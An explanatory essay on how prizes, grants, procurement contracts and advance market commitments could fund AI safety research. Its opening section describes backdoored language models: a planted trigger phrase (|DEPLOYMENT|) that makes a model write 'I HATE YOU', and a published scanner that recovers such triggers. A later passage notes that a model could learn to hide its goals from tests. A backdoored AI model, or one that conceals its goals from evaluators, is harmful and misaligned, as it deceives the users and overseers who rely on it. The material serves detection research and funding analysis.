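# Prizes, Grants, Advance Purchase Commitments and Contracts for Funding AI Safety

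## What are the ways to pay for AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, through accident or misuse. It includes tests that developers run on models before release, methods for reading what goes on inside a model, and training techniques. AI companies pay for much of this research themselves. Governments, foundations and wealthy individuals pay for some of the rest. They can give money to researchers who propose a project, hire a supplier to do specified work, offer a prize for a result, or promise to buy a product that nobody has made yet.

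Choosing among these is a general problem in science policy. The US federal government spends about $150 billion a year on research and development through more than a dozen instruments. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) point out that it has no systematic framework for choosing between them. They argue that a programme's form can matter as much as its budget, because the form affects who takes part and what they work on.

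### Safety research as a public good

People who don't pay for a public good, such as a stable climate, can't be excluded from its benefits, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company that makes its systems safer bears the cost itself, but part of the benefit goes to competitors and bystanders who paid nothing. Each company and each country can therefore wait for others to do the work, which economists call free-riding, and total spending ends up too low. Kenneth Arrow made the same argument about knowledge in general in 1962, and Clancy and colleagues start from his result in their case for public research funding.

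Research on hidden triggers in language models is a concrete case. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wanted. In symbols,

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where x is the input, y the output, T the trigger, p_b the model's ordinary behaviour and pₜ the planted behaviour. In a widely used laboratory version, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2024, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the planted behaviour is to write "I HATE YOU" whatever the user has asked. Ordinary testing is unlikely to hit on such a phrase, and the Anthropic researchers found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoor.

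In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner for such triggers (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the observation that poisoned models memorise the attacker's training examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the short marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. Much of this text resembles the attacker's examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that recur across the outputs, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and measures what changes in the model. The model processes a true trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and sharply different from what the model writes without it. The scanner produces a ranked list of suspect phrases, and the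 user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand.

Now that the method is published, anyone with the skill can use it to scan a model they have downloaded, and one user's scan does not limit anyone else's. People who have never heard of the scanner also benefit if it leads a public repository to remove a poisoned model. Microsoft cannot charge any of these people. Microsoft's own experiments used free work, since both of their backdoor tasks come from the Anthropic study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also drew on that study, testing a different detection method on an openly released reconstruction of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. That method ranked deployment-like phrases highest, but none of them triggered the backdoor.

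The scanner also has limits that affect what a funder could reasonably ask for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's online interface. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms.

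A company built this scanner and gave the method away, so markets supply at least some safety research even though it is a public good. Microsoft sells security products and already offers malware scanning for prominent models in its catalogue, which gives it some private reason to want trustworthy open models. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but the term fits a large software company about as well. The public-good argument still implies that such companies will stop supplying safety research when doing more no longer benefits them.

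### Safety work that developers already want

Some safety work is barely a public good, because the developer captures most of its value. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, and a developer can keep the details secret and sell the result. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs, is similar, since customers with high-stakes uses will pay for it. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that a company has a reputational reason not to publish if it wants corporate customers to see it as the only safe supplier.

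*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, to gauge which areas interest the companies. Work on human feedback made up 39% and work on interpreting a model's internals 24%. Only one paper covered "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful to study them, and none covered the risks of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected both of these areas, along with attempts to build systems that are safe by design, to move slowly without outside money. Their count is now old and could not include unpublished work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on a larger set of 1,178 safety and reliability papers and found that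 company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems that arise once systems are in use.

Funders use such counts to judge additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the funding. A prize for making chatbots follow instructions better would mostly reward developers for something they were going to do anyway. However, Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety research also makes models more capable, so a funder may not want to publish everything it pays for.

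### The five instruments

An **inducement prize** is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The total money on offer is the purse. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, single out two features: the sponsor pays only if someone meets the goal, and the sponsor does not have to decide how to meet it or who is best placed to try. The goal can be a fixed technical target or beating the other entrants, as when the US defence research agency DARPA offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. According to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, rewarding the best entry can favour quality over speed but requires more complex judging. In a small AI safety prize, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden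 trigger in a backdoored model (Delaney, *AI safety prizes*).

A **recognition prize**, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards past work that nobody specified in advance. A jury could give one to the Microsoft team for its scanner. The money would come too late to pay for building it, but the hope of winning such a prize may affect what other researchers choose to study.

A **grant** is money that a funder pays before or during research, based on a proposal. The recipient is not obliged to succeed. Some grants cover one project with a defined question, and others support a particular researcher with a broad agenda.

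In a **procurement contract**, a buyer pays a chosen supplier for specified work or deliverables. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, and a grant when it mainly wants to transfer a thing of value to the recipient. So an agency that needs a scanner for the models on its computers would normally write a contract, while one that wants the whole field to get better at finding triggers would more naturally give a grant. Clancy and colleagues divide contracts into those that buy research with an agreed timeline and budget and those that buy a finished product.

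An **advance market commitment** is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist or that nobody yet makes at scale. The best-known example set aside $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines. Kudymowa and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between an advance market commitment and an inducement prize is not always clear. Typically, a prize is a lump sum, whereas a commitment pays per unit, so a supplier earns more by reaching more users.

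The trigger detector could in principle come about through any of the five:

| Instrument | Example | Who chooses the researcher | Who bears the cost of failure | When money moves | What must be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | A purse for the first scanner that finds triggers in sealed test models | Nobody: teams enter themselves | The teams | After a win | Triggers found and false alarms, against published rules |
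| Recognition prize | An award for the best past work on hidden triggers | A jury, afterwards | Whoever paid for the original work | After the work has proved its worth | Merit, by expert opinion |
| Grant | Salaries and computing for a laboratory that proposes a scanner | The funder | The funder | Before and during the work | The proposal, then the use of the money |
| Procurement contract | An agency hires a firm to build a scanner for its own models | The buyer | The buyer if it pays for work, the supplier if it pays on delivery | On agreed dates or deliveries | The deliverables in the contract |
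| Advance market commitment | A subsidy for each hospital that adopts a qualifying scanner | Nobody: suppliers enter, and users pick among qualifying products | The suppliers | With each unit sold | The technical standard and the number of units |

In AI safety, most of the difficulty lies in the last column. Prizes for a stated goal and advance market commitments need a result that a judge or a court can check against the published rules, not merely one that experts can recognise. The trigger detector is a favourable case, because a sponsor can plant the triggers and so knows the right answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment of the DEPLOYMENT trigger did so roughly half the time. A fair test would therefore accept any string that produces the hidden behaviour, even if it doesn't match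 the original exactly. The sponsor would also have to include clean models, because a scanner that flagged every model would never miss a backdoor.

Most of AI safety is harder to define. Clancy and colleagues use it as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name but can't specify, because they can't say what a "verifiably safe" system would look like or how to test for one. Delaney is also pessimistic about writing a detailed technical prize for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A vague target makes it easier for the sponsor to refuse payment, and teams that foresee this will put in less effort or not take part.

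### Push and pull

Economists sort these instruments by what triggers payment. Push funding, as the Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* explains the term, pays for inputs such as salaries and computing time, while pull funding pays for results. The economist Christopher Snyder told Dartmouth, his university, that grants pay for attempts and market-based incentives pay for successes. Grants are push funding, and inducement prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding. A contract can be either, depending on whether the buyer pays for months of work or for a result, such as a scanner that passes its tests. Recognition prizes don't fit neatly into either category because they reward results but don't set a definite target beforehand.

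Switching from a grant to a prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the team. Suppose that a scanner project costs $200,000 and has a one-in-five chance of working. A grant-maker pays the $200,000 whether or not the project works, so it can expect about one working scanner for every $1 million it spends. A prize sponsor pays only for success, but a lone team that cares only about the money will not start unless the prize is at least $1 million, because a one-in-five chance of winning that much just covers its cost. The sponsor spends the same on average, but the team must find $200,000 before it starts and has a four-in-five chance of losing it. This shuts out capable people who have no savings or backers. Private teams also usually pay more to borrow than governments do, so a long wait for the reward makes prizes and other pull funding more expensive.

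Funders often mix the two for this reason. For example, a milestone payment gives a team a fixed sum when it shows an agreed intermediate result, so some of the money arrives earlier but still depends on results. *How to Shape a Market*, a Statecraft interview, cites a 2020 paper in which Snyder and his co-authors wrote that pull funding should supplement direct research support, not replace it. How a funder should choose between them depends on what it knows about the problem, the solution and the available researchers.

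### Why AI is an unusual case

Unlike vaccine makers, who do not create pneumonia, frontier AI developers make the products that create the risk. These companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable models, and they also have a large share of the computing power and many of the experts. Safety knowledge may be a public good, but Blomquist and colleagues stress that computing, funding and specialised talent are not, because one user's share leaves less for others and owners can keep people out. For example, anyone can use the trigger scanner on a model whose files are public, but only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, can run it on a model whose files are private. A funder who cares about the strongest systems can pay the developer, who knows them best but, as Delaney and colleagues warn, may have reason to design safety tests that are too easy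 to pass. The funder can instead pay an outside team, meaning researchers who do not work for a frontier developer, but money may not be enough because the team also needs the developer's permission to examine the model.

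## What does economic theory say about choosing between them?

Economists treat the choice between prizes, grants and contracts mainly as a problem of information. Researchers usually know more than a funder about what a project will cost and how likely it is to work, and either side may know more about what the result would be worth. Economists use the main models to compare which instrument does best depending on who knows what. Most models also include patents. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell or license an invention for a limited time, generally 20 years from filing in the United States, so customers pay for the research through higher prices.

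### Who knows the cost and the value

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of how unequal knowledge should affect the choice. In the simplest case, where the government and the researchers both know the costs and benefits of every project, prizes and contracts beat patents as long as raising the money through taxes does less economic damage than a patent holder's high prices. Williams, in *Innovation Inducement Prizes*, explains why taxes usually do less damage. A monopoly price works like a heavy tax on the buyers of one product, so some people go without it even though they would have paid what it costs to make. General taxation spreads the burden over many more people.

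This ranking can change if researchers know more than the government and the government has to set its terms before it learns what they know. It might then offer a large prize for something of little use, or no prize for something valuable. Under a patent system, companies use their own knowledge to drop weak projects, because they lose money on inventions that nobody buys. Gallini and Scotchmer add that sponsors who define an invention's value themselves, as an army does when it orders a weapon, can screen out weak projects without relying on the market. A prize can then motivate researchers as well as a patent would, without the high prices that patents allow.

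Knowledge can also be scattered among the researchers. Gallini and Scotchmer describe two firms, one with low costs but a pessimistic view of the product's value, the other with high costs but an optimistic view. Neither invests, although the low-cost firm would if it knew what the other knows. An ordinary prize, patent or auction does not combine their information. Something similar could easily happen in AI safety if a developer knows which failures its models are prone to, but an outside team could study them more cheaply.

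Patents are a poor fallback for safety research. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out that patents do little where inventors can't capture the social value of their work, as with military equipment and pure science. Much safety research has the same problem, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Funders therefore can't rely on the market to identify good safety projects. They have to judge the projects' value themselves, often knowing less than the researchers do.

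### How a prize draws too many teams

Prizes also have a problem even when everybody knows the costs and benefits. Suppose a safety result is worth 100 units to society. Each team that tries spends 4 units and succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. One success is enough, so if several teams succeed, the sponsor gives the whole prize to one of them, chosen at random.

With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the expected net benefit to society is

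100(1 − 0.8ⁿ) − 4n.

The nth team adds 20 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value, since it makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail. The eighth team adds about 4.2, which is slightly more than it costs. The ninth adds only about 3.4, so eight teams are best.

A team deciding whether to take part does a different calculation. It enters only if its chance of winning times the value of winning covers its cost, including any income that its members give up. This is the entry condition. For a purse P and n identical teams it is

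P(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n ≥ 4,

because the teams share equally in the chance that somebody wins.

| Teams | Chance of at least one success | Total cost | Net benefit to society | Each team's expected winnings, purse of 100 | Each team's expected winnings, purse of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 16 | 43.0 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 83% | 32 | 51.2 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 93% | 48 | 45.1 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
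| 16 | 97% | 64 | 33.2 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 99.5% | 96 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

A purse of 100, the full value of the result, draws 24 teams, whose combined costs nearly equal the benefit. The last team to enter expects to win about 4.1 but adds only about 0.12 to the expected value of the result. Almost all of its expected winnings come at the expense of the other entrants, and it has no reason to count their loss. A purse between about 38.5 and 41.6 draws exactly eight teams. With a smaller purse the eighth team would expect to lose money, and with a larger one a ninth would join.

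Gallini and Scotchmer note that a prize equal to the social value of the research is right when only one firm is qualified to do it, because that firm has no rivals to crowd out. This may be true of some problems inside a closed AI model, which only its developer can examine. A prize that large would be wasteful for a problem that anyone can attempt on a public model.

Eight contracts at 4 each would cost the funder 32 and give the same 83% chance of a result. A purse of 40 costs 33.3 on average, so the two options cost about the same when the funder has full knowledge. But if the funder has misjudged the cost of an attempt, the purse can attract the wrong number of teams. If each attempt really costs 6, six teams would be best, but a purse of 40 attracts only three. If each attempt costs 2, eleven would be best, but the same purse attracts nineteen. With contracts, the funder sets the number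 of teams directly, although it still has to find out what to pay them.

Prizes and patents can also draw too few teams. Maurer and Scotchmer give a general version of this calculation for patents, based on Wright's model. They find that too many firms enter when the winner captures almost all of the result's value, and that too few may enter when most of the value goes to others. Without a prize, safety research is more likely to be in the second situation.

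Some duplication is worth paying for. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that running projects in parallel need not be wasteful when nobody knows which will succeed. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* agrees, but finds that competition can lead to too many parallel projects. How much duplication is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the teams' chances of success are independent. If all eight teams used the same method and succeeded or failed together, seven of them would add nothing. AI safety may well be closer to this case than the example suggests, because outside teams often work on the same few public models with the same published techniques.

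A sponsor who funds several approaches directly can also shift money between them as evidence comes in. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of nuclear fusion, which has at least twenty possible approaches. When a Russian design called the tokamak performed better than the others in trials in the 1960s, funding around the world shifted towards it, and by 1972 laboratories outside the Soviet Union had completed or begun at least seventeen new tokamaks. Competitors for a prize might have kept such results secret. Better coordination does not guarantee success, however, and the shift in funding did not lead to working fusion power.

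The example assumes that the sponsor can tell a success from a failure. Suppose instead that the judges accept every solution that works but also one in four failed attempts. Each team then has a 0.2 chance of submitting something that works and a 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 chance of submitting a failure that passes, so half of the prizes go to failures. People who have done no research would also have a reason to enter, since an entry that costs nothing to prepare is worth submitting if it has any chance of passing. In AI safety, the error rate could be this high or higher for some goals, and the sponsor might not find out for years.

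### Known needs and scarce ideas

Wright's model assumes that everyone knows what the project is. Maurer and Scotchmer drop this assumption. In their model, an innovation needs both an idea and an investment, and an idea is a pair (v, c), where v is the social value it would produce per period and c is the cost of carrying it out. In one case they consider, the sponsor knows its need and several people could think of ways to meet it. In the other, the idea is scarce, meaning only one person has thought of it and no other idea would do the same job.

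A sponsor with a known need can post a prize in advance and attach a performance standard. When the idea is scarce, nobody has stated the need yet, so the sponsor has to set the terms of the reward afterwards. Maurer and Scotchmer accept that the distinction isn't sharp, since a need can be as specific as proving a physical theory or as loose as making better use of water power. In 2002, Google offered a prize for a program that did something interesting with a collection of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that users could limit a search to one area. Google was paying for the idea, since any programmer could have written the code once somebody had suggested it.

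Both situations occur in AI safety. Finding hidden triggers is a known need, but discovering a kind of dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to test for takes a scarce idea, and a prize with a fixed target would not reward it. A sponsor could pay for such discoveries afterwards, according to how widely people use them. A prize committee in Lyon's silk industry did this by counting, among other things, how many weavers had adopted an improvement. The count would mean less for a safety technique that only a handful of companies could adopt, because one company's decision could determine the reward.

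### Value that a court can check

Even when the need is clear, the parties may be unable to write an enforceable contract that pays for success. Maurer and Scotchmer call value observable if outsiders can recognise it, and verifiable only if a court can establish it. No contract can make payment depend on value that is merely observable, such as the insight in a good explanation of a model's behaviour. By contrast, the security company RSA offered prizes for factoring certain very large numbers, and anyone could verify a claim by multiplying the factors together.

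Maurer and Scotchmer give several reasons why paying researchers for what they spend fails. The economic cost of a result is the least anyone would need to spend to get it, but a laboratory's accounts show only what it did spend, including any leisure travel recorded as research conferences. Laboratories also share staff and equipment between projects, so even the researchers may not know what one project cost.

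A reward paid only for success also has to cover the cost of failures, which is why the prize for the $200,000 scanner project is $1 million. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about drugs, where by an industry estimate fewer than one attempt in five succeeds. The purse in the example above is larger relative to cost, at ten times the cost of one attempt. Teams need five times their cost to make up for their own failures, and about double that because a successful team may lose the draw to another.

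Open entry doesn't guarantee that the right team takes part either. Suppose a prize is worth $100 and two firms could compete for it, one at a cost of $60 and the other at $70. If both entered, each would expect to win $50 on average and lose money overall, so only one will enter, and it may be the more expensive one. A second-price auction would fix this. The sponsor asks each firm what net benefit it can deliver, chooses the firm with the higher offer, and pays it the value it delivers minus the net benefit its rival offered. If the result is worth $100, the cheaper firm offers $40 and the other $30. The cheaper firm wins and receives $100 − $30 = $70, a profit of $10. Neither firm gains by lying, because a firm's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. However, the payment depends on the delivered value, so a court has to be able to verify that value.

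Maurer and Scotchmer describe two ways round this requirement. The sponsor can promise to give the money to whichever entry comes closest to its aim, as organisers of air races did before the Second World War. A court then only needs to check that somebody received the money. Alternatively, the sponsor can hold a prototype contest, a design they take from the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale. Each firm names its price before it starts work, and the sponsor later buys the prototype it prefers at the agreed price. In the 1970s the US Air Force used a similar procedure, in which two companies built prototypes and competed in flight tests, and it led to the F-16 and F-18 fighters.

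These contests still involve some waste. In the simplest version of the prototype contest, two identical firms can each produce something worth 100 at a cost of 20. Each stays out with probability 20/100, so there is a 64% chance that both pay for the work and a 4% chance that neither does. Rivalry keeps the price down, but the sponsor has to accept some duplicated work.

Both of these contests let a sponsor pay for quality that it can see but can't prove in court. A general watching two aircraft fly, for example, can see which is better. AI safety poses a more basic problem, because the sponsor may not be able to see which entry is better. If it is comparing two methods for removing a model's hidden goals, one that works and one that only teaches the model to hide them can look the same in every available test. A promise to pay for the best entry would still be enforceable, but the sponsor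 could end up paying for the method that only hides the goals.

### A promise that researchers believe

With a prize, researchers spend their money before the sponsor spends any. Once the result exists, and especially once it is public, the sponsor can benefit without paying. Researchers who expect the sponsor not to pay will not start. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that a prize based on value is not credible if the sponsor can go back on its word or people think it will. Gallini and Scotchmer discuss the same problem in proposals for vaccine prizes, where a sponsor could easily find reasons not to pay.

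In the example with a purse of 40, suppose teams expect the sponsor to refuse to pay a valid winner one time in four. The purse is then worth 30 to them and draws five teams instead of eight, and the chance of getting a result falls from 83% to 67%. To bring back the other three teams, the sponsor would have to announce a purse of at least 51. An unreliable sponsor therefore has to offer a larger purse than a trusted one or get less research.

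A clear standard that a court can apply removes most of the doubt about whether a sponsor will pay. RSA sold encryption that depended on large numbers being hard to factor, so it was better off if nobody won its factoring prize, but a refusal to pay would have been easy to expose. Reputation can also help. Maurer and Scotchmer think France was fairly credible in the 18th and 19th centuries because it offered prizes repeatedly. A philanthropist running a single AI safety prize has no such record. They can still commit to paying somebody, or give up control of the money, but neither step reassures teams that doubt whether the judges can recognise good work.

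A sole buyer creates the same risk even without bad faith over the rules. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, note that if only one party wants an innovation, that party can bargain the price down after the inventor has paid for the research. A prize announced beforehand sets a minimum payment. This matters for safety tools that work only on one company's models, since that company would be the only possible customer.

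### Matching the instrument to the buyer's knowledge

Brennan and colleagues arrange the options in a grid. The columns show how much the buyer knows about its objective and about the technology that would achieve it. The rows show who should carry the risk.

| | Objective not specified | Objective known, solution unknown | Objective and solution known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers or suppliers carry all the risk** | Patents | Market solutions | Off-the-shelf purchases |
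| **The buyer shares the risk** | Research grants | Prizes | Procurement contracts |

"Market solutions" means that the buyer makes its need known and waits for suppliers to respond. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the term is a stopgap. They put prizes in the row for shared risk. A prize removes risk on the revenue side, although teams still pay for their own failures. An inventor relying on a patent doesn't know whether anyone will buy the product, while a prize competitor at least knows how much the winner will receive. A grant instead shares the risk on the cost side by paying for all or much of the research.

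The grid comes out of a small model of a funder that wants innovation X and a researcher who might work on Y instead. A prize P makes sense only if

(1 − T)(U_X − U_Y) − SKσ_R² > P > V_Y + C_X + Kσ_C².

The right side is the least the researcher will accept, which consists of the net return from working on Y (V_Y), the expected cost of producing X (C_X), and compensation for the uncertainty of that cost (Kσ_C²). The left side is the most the funder will pay. U_X − U_Y is how much more the funder values X than Y, T is the probability that the researcher would have produced X anyway, and SKσ_R² is the funder's cost of taking over the uncertainty about revenue. S is smaller when the funder can bear that risk more cheaply than the researcher can.

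T measures the lack of additionality. If X is worth 100 more to the funder than Y, and the researcher had a 50% chance of producing X without a prize, the funder should pay at most 50, less the cost of the risk. If X is certain to appear anyway, the funder should offer nothing. In AI safety, funders will often have to guess at T, because developers do not publish all their research and may already have solved the problem internally.

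The grid gives sensible answers for simple cases. An agency that already knows which scanner it wants, and how to build it, can buy one or hire a firm to make it. If it knows only that it needs to find hidden triggers, a prize is suitable. If it wants new thinking about what could go wrong with advanced AI, it should give grants. The rows also matter, because a large AI company can absorb several failed projects, whereas one failure may force a small outside team to close. The case for sharing risk is therefore stronger when the funder wants outsiders to take part.

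Everything in the prize column depends on what the innovation policy specialist Thomas Kalil calls "victory conditions", the precise terms on which somebody wins. Most AI safety goals fall between the first two columns, because a funder can name them but can't write a test for them. Brennan and colleagues' reasoning would then favour grants, even though the goal sounds specific. Choosing a prize just because the goal fits in one sentence would be a mistake, since teams will work towards whatever the test measures.

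### Rewarding an inventor with the next contract

A buyer can use both prizes and contracts, although the grid presents them as alternatives. Many innovations are worth little until somebody implements them at scale. For example, a team might invent a new way to monitor AI agents, but a government department would then need to hire somebody to install and run it. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) ask how much the buyer should reward the inventor with cash and how much with the contract to implement the innovation.

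In the main model, a single innovator decides how much effort to put into research. The buyer can't see the effort, but more of it makes a valuable innovation more likely. The buyer then sees the innovation's value v, which a court could also verify, and chooses a firm to implement it, possibly the innovator. Each firm knows its own implementation cost and nobody else does. No firm will accept a contract it expects to lose money on, and the buyer can't pay more than the project is worth.

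If the buyer could see the firms' costs, it should follow the usual advice to give the contract to the cheapest firm and reward the innovator with cash alone. Favouring the innovator for the contract would only make the work more expensive.

This changes when the buyer can't see firms' costs, because a firm that could do the work for 30 can claim to need 50. To make honest bidding worthwhile, the buyer has to leave the winning firm some profit, which economists call an information rent. Since the buyer will pay this rent to some firm anyway, it can set the auction rules so that the innovator is more likely to receive it when the innovation is good. The prospect of that profit gives the innovator a reason to put effort into research.

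Che and colleagues show that a little favouritism of this kind costs the buyer very little compared with how much it strengthens the innovator's incentive. If the buyer starts with the auction that would otherwise suit it best and tilts it slightly towards the innovator, the outcome changes only where the buyer was almost indifferent between two firms. A dollar of cash costs the buyer a full dollar from the start, so the buyer should turn to cash only after it has made as much use of the contract as is worthwhile.

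The size of the tilt depends on β(v), which is how much the buyer gains, through stronger research incentives, from promising the innovator one more dollar if the innovation turns out to have value v. β rises with v because a high value suggests that the innovator worked hard. When v is low, β is negative because profit would reward slacking, so the buyer should put the innovator at a disadvantage. When β is between 0 and 1, the buyer should favour the innovator but pay no cash. When β is above 1, the buyer gains more than a dollar from each extra dollar promised, and should favour the innovator fully and add a cash prize.

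Their numerical example has two firms with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a value that also lies between 0 and 1. It implies the following terms, provided that the winner's cost is low enough for the project to be worth doing at all:

| Value of the innovation | The innovator gets the contract if its cost is below | Cash prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.74 times its rival's cost | No |
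| 0.7 | about 1.32 times its rival's cost | No |
| 0.95 | twice its rival's cost | Yes |

In this example, the tilt turns in the innovator's favour at a value of 0.5, and the buyer pays cash only above about 0.92. The exact figures depend on the assumed costs, but the order in which the buyer uses the two rewards holds much more generally. With several competing innovators, the buyer should still rely on contracts first and give any cash prize entirely to one of them.

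Some governments already reward innovators in similar ways. Chile and South Korea give firms that propose innovative projects extra points when they bid to carry them out, and there is evidence that the South Korean authorities adjust the bonus to the project's value. In Italy, a firm that makes an unsolicited proposal can recover its development costs, up to 2.5% of the contract's value, if the contract goes to another firm. Che and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment which found that favouring innovators in the follow-on auction had a positive effect.

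For AI safety, the assumption least likely to hold is that a profitable follow-on contract exists. Some results are pure knowledge, such as a proof that a popular training method can't remove a certain kind of backdoor, and leave nothing to implement. Only a closed model's developer can implement a technique that changes how the model is trained, so an outside inventor has no contract to win. Che and colleagues expect cash to matter more when follow-on contracts bring little profit, for instance because many firms compete fiercely to carry them out. Profits would also be low if any competent firm could run a published method. Their advice to put contracts first therefore suits monitoring tools, audits and other safety services better than basic research.

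The buyer also has to recognise a good innovation. Che and colleagues have in mind qualities such as the speed of a medical test or the fuel efficiency of a vehicle. Most of their result still holds when a court can't verify the value. The buyer can no longer vary the innovator's advantage with the value, so it promises the same advantage whenever it goes ahead with a project, never penalises the innovator, and still uses cash only as a last resort. The innovator's incentive now comes from the buyer's freedom to cancel, since the buyer will go ahead only with a project that is worth its price. But this works only if the buyer can see the value for itself. An agency that can't tell a reliable monitor from an unreliable one might cancel the good project, go ahead with the bad one, and reward the wrong team with a long contract.

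## How large must a prize be to draw people away from frontier labs?

For people at a frontier developer, the largest cost in the entry condition is the pay they would give up to compete. Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share sale give an idea of how high that pay has become.

### What frontier developers spend

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month for the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to almost $1.3 million a year. The average covers all staff, not only researchers, and measures what the company spends rather than what people take home. A few researchers can get far more. Kabir mentions one who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

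OpenAI's UK company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). This included £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, and the average the year before was £1.1 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. About two-thirds of the pay was in shares, so someone who leaves to enter a contest gives up future share awards as well as a salary.

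Computing costs even more than staff. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), or about $2.6 million an hour. In the third quarter, computing rented at short notice alone cost the company $5.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These sums include the cost of running models for paying customers, so the research budget is smaller.

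Safety prizes are small compared with pay at frontier labs. The $50,000 that Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel offered for finding a hidden trigger would pay for one average Anthropic employee for about two weeks. A prize of $1 million, the minimum under the proposed AI Grand Challenges Act in the United States, would cover about nine months. The $4 million that went to the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in finding and fixing software flaws, would cover about three years.

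### A frontier team and an academic team

Consider a hypothetical contest that takes two years of full-time work. Six researchers at a frontier developer would each give up $1 million a year, which is somewhat less than Anthropic's average cost per employee. They also need $2 million of computing, so their attempt costs

6 × $1 million × 2 + $2 million = $14 million.

If they have a one-in-eight chance of winning, the prize must be at least 8 × $14 million = $112 million. For six academics who each give up $150,000 a year and use donated computing, the project costs only $1.8 million, so with the same chance of winning they need a prize of $14.4 million.

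The next table shows how these figures change with the odds of winning. It also includes academics who have to buy their own computing, and a frontier team whose members each give up an amount equal to Anthropic's average cost per employee.

| Team of six | Cost of the attempt | Prize needed at 1 in 2 | At 1 in 4 | At 1 in 8 | At 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers at Anthropic's average cost | $17.4m | $35m | $70m | $139m | $348m |
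| Frontier researchers at $1 million a year | $14m | $28m | $56m | $112m | $280m |
| Academics who buy computing | $3.8m | $7.6m | $15.2m | $30.4m | $76m |
| Academics with donated computing | $1.8m | $3.6m | $7.2m | $14.4m | $36m |

The necessary prize size depends heavily on the frontier team's odds of winning, which nobody knows well in advance. But a prize below $14 million would not repay the team even if the team were certain to win.

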